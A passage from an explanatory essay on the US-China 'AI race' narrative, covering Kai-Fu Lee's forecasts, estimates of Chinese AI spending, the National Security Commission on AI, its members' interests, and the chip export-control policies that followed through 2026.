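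American research was still more influential on average, and by Ding's count the United States had about twice as many AI researchers. China was ahead in several measures of volume and was gaining quickly in others, but it had not taken the lead overall.

### How much the Chinese government spent

Claims about state spending did as much as Lee's book to make China look unbeatable. In July 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China's total spending on AI systems was $12 billion in 2017 and predicted that it would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, but she did not explain her method. Commentators then compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development, as though both figures measured the same thing.

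Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, used published records to estimate the Chinese government's spending on AI research. They took the finance ministry's totals for 2018 and searched descriptions of grants and funding calls for AI projects. From these, they estimated that AI made up 1 to 3 percent of basic research and 3 to 10 percent of applied research and development. For the military, they had only a large sum that the ministry had not itemized. They assumed that up to 60 percent of it was defense research and that 1 to 10 percent of that went to AI.

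Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government was spending 2.0 to 8.4 billion dollars a year on AI research. They had very little confidence in the exact figures but were fairly sure that it was not spending tens of billions. The US government planned to spend about 5 billion in 2020, including nearly 1 billion on civilian research, so the two governments were spending roughly similar amounts. State-backed venture funds may have put another 2 to 8 billion into Chinese AI businesses in 2018, but most of that would not have gone to research, and a fair comparison would also have to count America's much larger private investment.

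The military estimate was the weakest part. According to the South China Morning Post, researchers at the same Georgetown center later examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and found that China's armed forces might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more. That would still be parity, far from the lopsided spending the 70-billion figure suggested.

### What kind of data

Lee liked to say that if data was the new oil, China was the new Saudi Arabia. But oil is much the same wherever it comes from, and data is not. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), separated five things that the comparison runs together:

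- **Quantity** favored neither side clearly. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly in China, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world.
- **Depth**, meaning how much a company knows about each user, favored China, where people did more of their daily business through phones.
- **Quality** favored the United States, whose hospitals, companies and public offices had more accurate records in formats that computers could read.
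- **Diversity** favored the United States too. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces may do badly in Ethiopia or Norway.
- **Access** to data from public spaces favored China, because city governments shared camera footage with companies. Many of the cameras had no AI, however, and officials often could not combine the recordings.

McAfee added that data loses value at different speeds. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge stays useful for decades, but last week's search for a film is little help in predicting what someone wants today. A large, constant flow of data matters much more in web search and advertising than in recognizing pictures. He also noticed a tension in the book. Lee argued that American internet companies had failed in China because the market there was peculiar, but if it was that peculiar, data from it would be of little use elsewhere.

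Sheehan ended by noting that some new systems generated their own training data through simulation. If such methods spread, they would undercut Lee's case altogether, because data would matter less, he wrote, and advanced chips and research talent would matter more.

### The forecast in 2026

By 2023, the target year for Lee's forecasts, the most important AI systems were large language models, which fit none of his four waves. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The next breakthrough had already happened when Lee wrote that AI had seen only one breakthrough, because Google researchers had published the network design behind these models in 2017.

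These models learn mainly from text that any well-funded company can collect, which made records of Chinese taxi rides and takeaway meals much less valuable than Lee expected. Training them takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and hardware was China's weakest driver in Ding's index. American export controls later made China's chip shortage worse. Sheehan had been right that chips and talent would become more important, though this was due more to the size of the new models than to simulated data.

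In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent in March on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The top ratings were about 1,500, so the gap was some 40 points, and the American model would win roughly 56 of every 100 votes between the two. Arena mostly tests short conversations, so the gap could be larger in long, difficult work.

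Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the Chinese total of $12.4 billion. State funds narrow that gap by an uncertain amount. Chinese laboratories are only months behind despite having much less private money. This is good evidence for one part of Lee's argument, that capable engineers can catch up quickly once others have shown what works, but it does not show that they can take the lead.

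Lee's record on the individual waves is mixed. He was largely right about internet AI. He had praised the news app Toutiao, whose owner, ByteDance, later made TikTok a worldwide success. TikTok's success also weakens McAfee's objection that Chinese internet companies did badly abroad. In robotics, China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, although many such robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in both countries, but they took longer than the "couple of years" Lee expected.

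Patents still show the pattern of 2018. CIW reports that China holds 74.2 percent of the world's AI patents, while American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports that model releases by Chinese developers have increased 22-fold since 2018, compared with nearly sevenfold for the United States.

Lee's central claim, that China is better at using AI, remains in dispute. A report from JPMorganChase lists the country's "aggressive push to diffuse AI throughout the economy" among its strengths, along with cheap models, engineering talent and plentiful energy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues nearly the reverse of Lee's thesis. He finds that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and points to its slow adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of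 skills. A government push is only evidence of effort, and settling the dispute would require comparable figures on how firms in both countries use AI.

In 2018 Lee wrote that reasoning and planning were beyond AI's reach, but he no longer assumes that AI will stay narrow. His September 2026 book, *AI Native*, is a guide for businesses. In its description of the book, Penguin Random House asks what happens when "human thinking" becomes "practically free".

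## The National Security Commission on AI and the turn to policy, 2018–2022

In August 2018, a month before Lee's book came out, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defense authorization act for 2019, the yearly law that sets policy for the US armed forces. The commission would turn talk of an AI race into detailed proposals for laws and spending. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists competition with China among the concerns behind the act's two sections on AI, alongside ethics and partnerships with private companies.

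The act, as reproduced in NSCAI (2020), told the Commission to consider how the United States could "advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. Congress had therefore already decided that AI development should move faster, and wanted advice on how. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) expressed doubt that this budget and timetable were enough for such a broad task. The final report was due in October 2020 and came out in March 2021.

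### The fifteen commissioners

Republicans in Congress chose six of the 15 commissioners, Democrats chose six, and President Trump's cabinet chose three. Inside Defense, a trade publication, compiled the list from congressional records after the Pentagon declined to comment.

Four commissioners were serving executives of large technology companies: Andrew Moore of Google, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had been Google's chief executive. Two more, Gilman Louie and Chris Darby, were technology investors, and Darby headed a venture fund backed by the CIA. The other eight came from government, universities and research institutes, and included the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office.

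All four executives worked for companies that sold cloud computing, which AI developers rent in large amounts. Amazon and Oracle were fighting each other in court at the time over an enormous Pentagon cloud program.

### The case for acting

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens NSCAI's *Final Report*, that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners expected enemies to use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and drone swarms too fast for human operators to counter without AI of their own. They also warned in the report that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". The forecast is hard to test because it depended on that condition and American policy did change.

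The commissioners also wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Much of the urgency depends on this argument that a small lead can compound. But Schmidt and Work described AI in their letter as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which would shorten any lead. Each statement could be true of a different part of the technology, for example the first of chip plants and the second of published software.

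The main recommendations were expensive:

- **Defense.** The armed forces and intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025, with shared digital systems, trained staff and faster purchasing.
- **Research.** The government should double its non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That is five doublings from about $1 billion, roughly what it had planned to spend in 2020.
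- **Chips.** The country should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Schmidt and Work put the cost of reviving production at home at perhaps $35 billion, and noted that a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.
- **Trade.** The United States and its allies should coordinate export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.
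- **Organization.** The vice president should lead a new Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, and a Digital Service Academy should train government technologists.

Schmidt and Work expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They compared it with the interstate highway system, to which Congress had committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

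### Restraint in the report

The commissioners rejected the most popular comparison of the time, writing that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". They expected AI to reshape many other fields, so no single achievement could end the contest. They still called it a race and titled half the report "Winning the Technology Competition". Summaries that present the report as a call to race are fair but incomplete.

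The commissioners wrote that "deep academic and commercial interconnections" with China complicated any response, and they proposed controls on particular technologies rather than a complete break. Schmidt was still wary of a break a year later. In his foreword to a 2022 Carnegie Endowment study of "decoupling", he praised its author for asking where the growing calls for a hard separation would end.

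The commissioners also asked the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They proposed regular discussions with competitors about how AI could destabilize a crisis, and international standards for testing autonomous weapons. But they opposed a global ban on such weapons because they thought it was neither feasible nor in America's interest, and argued that well-tested ones could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorized their use.

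### Who gained from the framing

Critics argue that people who stood to profit from the idea of a race did much to spread it. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls. Transformer based its critical history largely on that paper. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a narrower claim that Ó hÉigeartaigh had made elsewhere, that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

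Critics often cite Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony of April 2018, though it is a weaker example than they suggest. After the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, a senator asked the Facebook chief what kind of regulation would not help. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg supported "special consent" for face recognition, then said American companies must be free to innovate or "fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, presents the remark about China as a warning against consent rules, which he had just endorsed.

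AI Now has better evidence in the notes Zuckerberg brought to Congress, which a news photographer captured. His prepared response to any proposal to break up Facebook was "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group argued that several antitrust bills threatened national security, and 12 former security officials signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all 12 had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

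Sam Altman's reported warning in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a more serious case, because he was using a factual claim to seek public money. China's AI plan of that year does not support the claim. However, the *New Yorker*'s evidence about his motive is one official's judgment.

Schmidt had extensive financial interests. The privacy group EPIC requested his financial disclosure under the freedom-of-information law, and the government withheld all 38 pages, according to EPIC. A CNBC investigation, reposted by Newsio, reported that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the Commission, but found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. He told the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) that he had "numerous investments" and was a director, officer or adviser of companies including Rebellion Defense, a military software firm.

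The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that he had sought personal and business connections with China's AI industry while warning about it. The group says its findings raise questions about his investment strategy in China. The findings also suggest that he had something to lose from a complete break with China.

The commissioners' interests and their advice overlapped most clearly in cloud computing. They proposed a national research infrastructure that would give academics access to computing power, and AI Now expected the government to rent most of it from the same large companies. But AI Now also credited the commissioners with a detailed warning that concentration in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, which executives who wanted only to protect their own companies would probably have left out.

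Defenders of the Commission can say that industry members were there by design. Few people outside the big companies had put AI to work in a large organization, and Schmidt and Work wrote that their business members were the most frustrated by the government's slowness because they knew it could be done. Both parties also appointed commissioners, who reached consensus on the main points. That is good evidence that the report was not partisan, but much weaker evidence against the charge of industry influence, since both parties had appointed technology executives.

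A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to profit. America's dependence on Taiwanese chips was a real vulnerability, and Lawfare accepts that some of the national security arguments are justified, though it criticizes how executives use them. Other claims were less well supported. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The available estimates of public spending for 2018 showed rough parity, and American private investment was far larger.

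He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, instead attribute the framing largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to security and ideological competition because it has both civilian and military uses. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since defense officials had their own reasons to worry about China and companies found those worries useful. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 linked freedom from regulation with American values, and that senators then took up the link. One chief executive at the hearings warned against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Zuckerberg had worried about Chinese competitors under looser rules, so executives used China as an argument against regulation whether its rules seemed too loose or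 too strict.

### Which recommendations became law

The Commission's best-documented success came two months before its final report. Congress put 19 of its recommendations into the defense authorization act for 2021, according to a former Commission spokesperson quoted in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. They included testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking and funding civilian AI research. The act became law on 1 January 2021 (U.S. Code, 2024). In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told Congress that they had delivered recommendations continuously and thanked it for adopting some of them. They supplied draft bills and executive orders with the final report, so later borrowing can be traced in the wording.

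Another part of the same law, set out in the U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource of shared computing and data for academics. Credit for this idea is harder to assign. The task force later cited the Commission's report, but a Stanford University institute says it had the idea first.

The chip subsidies were close in size to what the Commission had advised. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $39 billion for manufacturing, compared with the $35 billion that Schmidt and Work had suggested. In an email that EPIC (2021) obtained, Schmidt told Commission staff that "we should say something" about reliance on Taiwan's leading chipmaker and called for a disaster plan in case the supply stopped. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* concludes that he and his proxies played a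 major role in shaping the act.

But Congress had already authorized chip subsidies in the January 2021 law, though it had not funded them. A chip shortage was also stopping car factories, which gave members of Congress with no interest in AI a reason to vote for the money. The Commission probably strengthened the case and may have affected the amount. The record does not show that the subsidies would have failed without it.

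In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The Commission had proposed controls on equipment, coordinated with allies, but the administration also restricted the chips themselves and acted alone. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in The Cairo Review, says that acting alone dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute.

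The aim had also moved beyond the Commission's target. In a speech that September, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible in some technologies, including advanced chips. He spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organization that Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work. His appearance there shows that Schmidt's circle had access to the administration, but it doesn't show who had persuaded whom.

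The evidence of influence through people is better. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the controls to several officials who had worked at CSET, the Georgetown research center, and then at the White House, naming Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Only Matheny had been a commissioner, so the evidence that CSET shaped the policy is stronger than the evidence that the Commission did. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, is also CSET's.

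Other recommendations were carried out only partly or not at all. By the end of 2022, the government had created neither a Technology Competitiveness Council nor a Digital Service Academy. The commissioners had wanted a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, but its budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Congress and two administrations adopted the recommendations that suited them, most readily those that other groups also wanted.

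### Opposite policies from the same premise

The Biden administration tightened its chip controls repeatedly until it left office in January 2025. Several of its officials had come to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. On that view, selling advanced chips to China shortened America's lead in the race to AGI, which mattered most.

President Trump's administration kept the race framing but changed the goal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up data center construction and spreading American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that America would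 win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". If that is the goal, refusing to sell chips to China can help China by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

The administration did not follow this reasoning consistently. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, and that summer it decided to let sales resume. In December 2025 Trump announced a further loosening that allowed Nvidia to ship its more powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the H200 decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

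Think tanks have used the race framing to defend both strict controls and the spread of American technology. The Hudson Institute, which wants strict controls, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race." It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that holding China back is not enough and that America must also spread its own technology, or other countries will build their AI on Chinese foundations.

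AI companies divided along similar lines, often in keeping with their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, called the controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model developers, wanted them tighter. Anyone who charges that "industry" used the race to get the policies it wanted therefore needs to specify which companies and policies they mean.

Calling AI a race mainly made opposition harder. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, for example, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both and blames the arms-race framing for a willingness to sacrifice safeguards at home. But agreeing on the goal did not settle whether winning required fewer regulations, more public research, tighter export controls or more exports.

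### China's draft controls and the talks

China has since moved to restrict exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published that month, reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites or apps. Already public technology is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so China's open-weight models could mostly keep spreading. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

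*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The draft is consistent with that warning but is only weak evidence for it. A government with AI companies close to the frontier has other reasons to control what they sell, and China exempted much of what a country intent on racing would keep to itself.

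Some direct testimony suggests that the framing made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The two governments have nonetheless acted on one of the Commission's proposals. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and had no means of verification. In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper dated 2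 June, saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between them.
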